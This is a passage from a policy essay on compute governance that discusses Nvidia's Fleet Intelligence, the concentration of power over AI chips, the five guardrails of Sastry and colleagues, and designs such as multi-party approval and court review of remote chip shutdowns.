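The European Union has limited alternatives. It wanted to raise its share of world chip manufacturing from 10 to 20 per cent by 2030, but Kellerman cites estimates that it will reach only 11.7 per cent. ASML's monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines gives Europe some bargaining power, but not an AI chip to replace Nvidia's.

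Nvidia's new requirement applies only to neoclouds outside the United States. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, expects the company's wider changes to matter particularly for partners with business in Malaysia and Singapore, two countries covered by new American rules on remote access. Several smuggling cases do involve companies in that region, and a supplier may set conditions on its sales, but customers will find it difficult to refuse those conditions when one company has most of the market.

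Gomes would give oversight of AI to a multilateral body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear technology. This would partly answer the sovereignty objection, because no single government would control the mechanism. But the United States would have to give up some of its advantage, and may see little reason to do so while it has a large lead in chips.

### Concentration of power

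Sastry and colleagues say that control over computing power is now fairly widely distributed. They warn that centralising authority over large clusters would concentrate control of an increasingly important resource, and that centralised power has in the past helped governments suppress dissent and entrench inequality, and has contributed to bad economic decisions. Companies may also capture the regulator, getting it to serve their interests instead of the public's.

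At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang of successfully lobbying against export restrictions in the previous year's defence bill (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). She also suggested that donations to President Trump's projects had bought Nvidia lenient treatment. Huang said he had given $25 million towards a White House ballroom but insisted that Nvidia had complied with export law (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026).

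If Warren is right, a company used its influence to weaken the rules. Critics of regulation more often fear that large companies will support expensive rules because their smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Both could happen in compute governance, since a chip seller benefits from loose export controls while an established AI developer may benefit from a costly licence.

Supporters of compute governance can reply that unregulated compute concentrates power too. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Gomes cites a 2024 study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered GPUs. China and the United States together had 49 regions with GPUs, almost as many as the 52 in the rest of the world. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this concentration but say that compute providers don't seem to use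 their power for political ends now and might in future.

The reply shows that leaving compute alone wouldn't keep power dispersed, but not that a government should have more power. A government already has police, courts and regulators, so giving it a veto over five companies' machines may create a more dangerous concentration of power than today's. The reply is a much stronger argument for measures that limit companies without giving the state control over their chips, such as reporting requirements, or that widen access, such as compute funds for universities.

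Compute governance is practical because so few companies make AI chips and own large clusters, so it also depends on some of the concentration it might be expected to reduce. A regulator that relied on this concentration would have a reason to dislike new competitors, even if they made the market healthier.

### The five guardrails

Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails against these harms. The first is to exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing. They say that only large companies could afford a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in Biden's executive order. That was true in 2024, but a fixed threshold covers smaller firms as computing gets cheaper. Gomes cites a fall in hardware costs of about 30 per cent a year, close to the rate implied by a two-year doubling in price-performance. A run that costs $520 million now would then cost, after ten years,

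$520 million × 0.7¹⁰ ≈ $15 million

The cost of a run would fall below $100 million in less than five years. If complying with the rule cost $1 million per run, compliance would add 0.2 per cent to the cost of a run today but about 7 per cent after ten years.

Raising the threshold to about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP over those ten years would keep the cost of a covered run constant. But better methods would let smaller runs produce more capable models, so the exemption would cover increasingly powerful ones. California's revenue test is a partial solution. Governments can also abandon the guardrail, as the Commerce Department did when it proposed identifying every foreign cloud customer, however small.

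The second guardrail is to use privacy-preserving practices and technologies. One model is the "information barrier" in nuclear arms control, which shows inspectors just enough about a warhead to check that it complies with an agreement. Sastry and colleagues suggest that an AI regulator might similarly receive only a yes or no on whether a computation followed the rules. This would protect secrets well as long as the answer is yes, but after a no, the regulator would have to find out whether the company broke the rules or the device made a mistake, which would probably mean seeing more. Simpler precautions, such as asking for less information and limiting who can read it, are possible today.

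The third guardrail would limit compute controls to cases where governments have to act before harm occurs, for example because the harm would be too large for anyone to compensate. This would rule out licensing chips to prevent ordinary consumer complaints, which fines and lawsuits can handle. But Sastry and colleagues count risks to national security among these cases, and governments can apply that label very widely. The guardrail needs a narrower definition to restrain a government that wants more control.

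The fourth is to review controls at least once a year. As a possible model, the report mentions an American programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins that must review its list at least every two years. Regular reviews help keep a threshold from becoming outdated, but they can extend controls as easily as relax them. Frequent changes can also make it hard for companies to plan, as when the United States reversed its position on the H20 within three months.

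The fifth guardrail is a set of legal safeguards, preferably written into statute. Some would limit what a regulator may demand and from whom. Others would provide public consultation, whistleblower protection, internal inspectors, consumer advocates and access to the courts. These safeguards could do more than the other four guardrails to prevent abuse, but they mostly protect people inside the country that makes the rules. A data-centre owner in Malaysia who is subject to American rules, for example, cannot vote in American elections and may have little chance of success in an American court.

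### Designs that limit abuse

Engineers and lawmakers could also build limits into the controls themselves. Parts of these designs already exist, but mostly outside compute governance.

| Design | What exists | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-party approval | Cryptographic signatures by several parties, and similar locks on nuclear weapons | Joint approval of training runs |
| Open-source firmware | An open-source reporting program in Fleet Intelligence, which is software | An open-source guarantee processor |
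| Privacy-preserving proofs | Attestation, and information barriers for warheads | Efficient and secure proofs of training |
| Court review | General powers to review many regulators' decisions | A dedicated procedure for remote shutdowns |
| Expiry dates | Laws and licences that end on a set date | An off-switch power that ends without stopping the chips |

If multi-party approval requires all five members of a group to sign before a chip may run, no single member can authorise a dangerous job, but any one of them can block a harmless one. If each member wrongly refused 5 per cent of harmless requests, independently of the others, the group would block 23 per cent of them. Requiring only three signatures would reduce this to about 0.1 per cent, but three careless members could then approve something dangerous. To prevent abuse of an off-switch, stopping a chip should also require several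 signatures. Sastry and colleagues also point out that members need information about a training run to judge it, which creates another opportunity for leaks.

Open-source code helps owners check what a mechanism does. TecnoAndroid describes the Fleet Intelligence program on customers' servers as open source and able only to read data. Customers can therefore inspect what data the program collects, but not how Nvidia or the US government later uses that data. If firmware were open source, owners would also need a way to confirm that the chip runs the published version.

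An off-switch can shut down chips much faster than a court can review the decision. If a court took 30 days to reverse a mistaken shutdown of 20,000 H100s, the owner would lose about $81 million of computing time. A law could require a judge's approval before any shutdown except in an emergency, and compensation if there turned out to be no emergency. American export controls are a poor starting point for such a law, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the usual rules on judicial review.

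An expiry date on the regulator's legal power conflicts with chip licences that have to be renewed. If the power ends and the regulator stops issuing licences, every chip that needs one will stop working. Designers could make chips keep running when no new licence arrives, but then a smuggler could escape control by disconnecting them. A law could order the regulator to issue permanent licences before its power ends, but owners would have to trust the regulator to comply.
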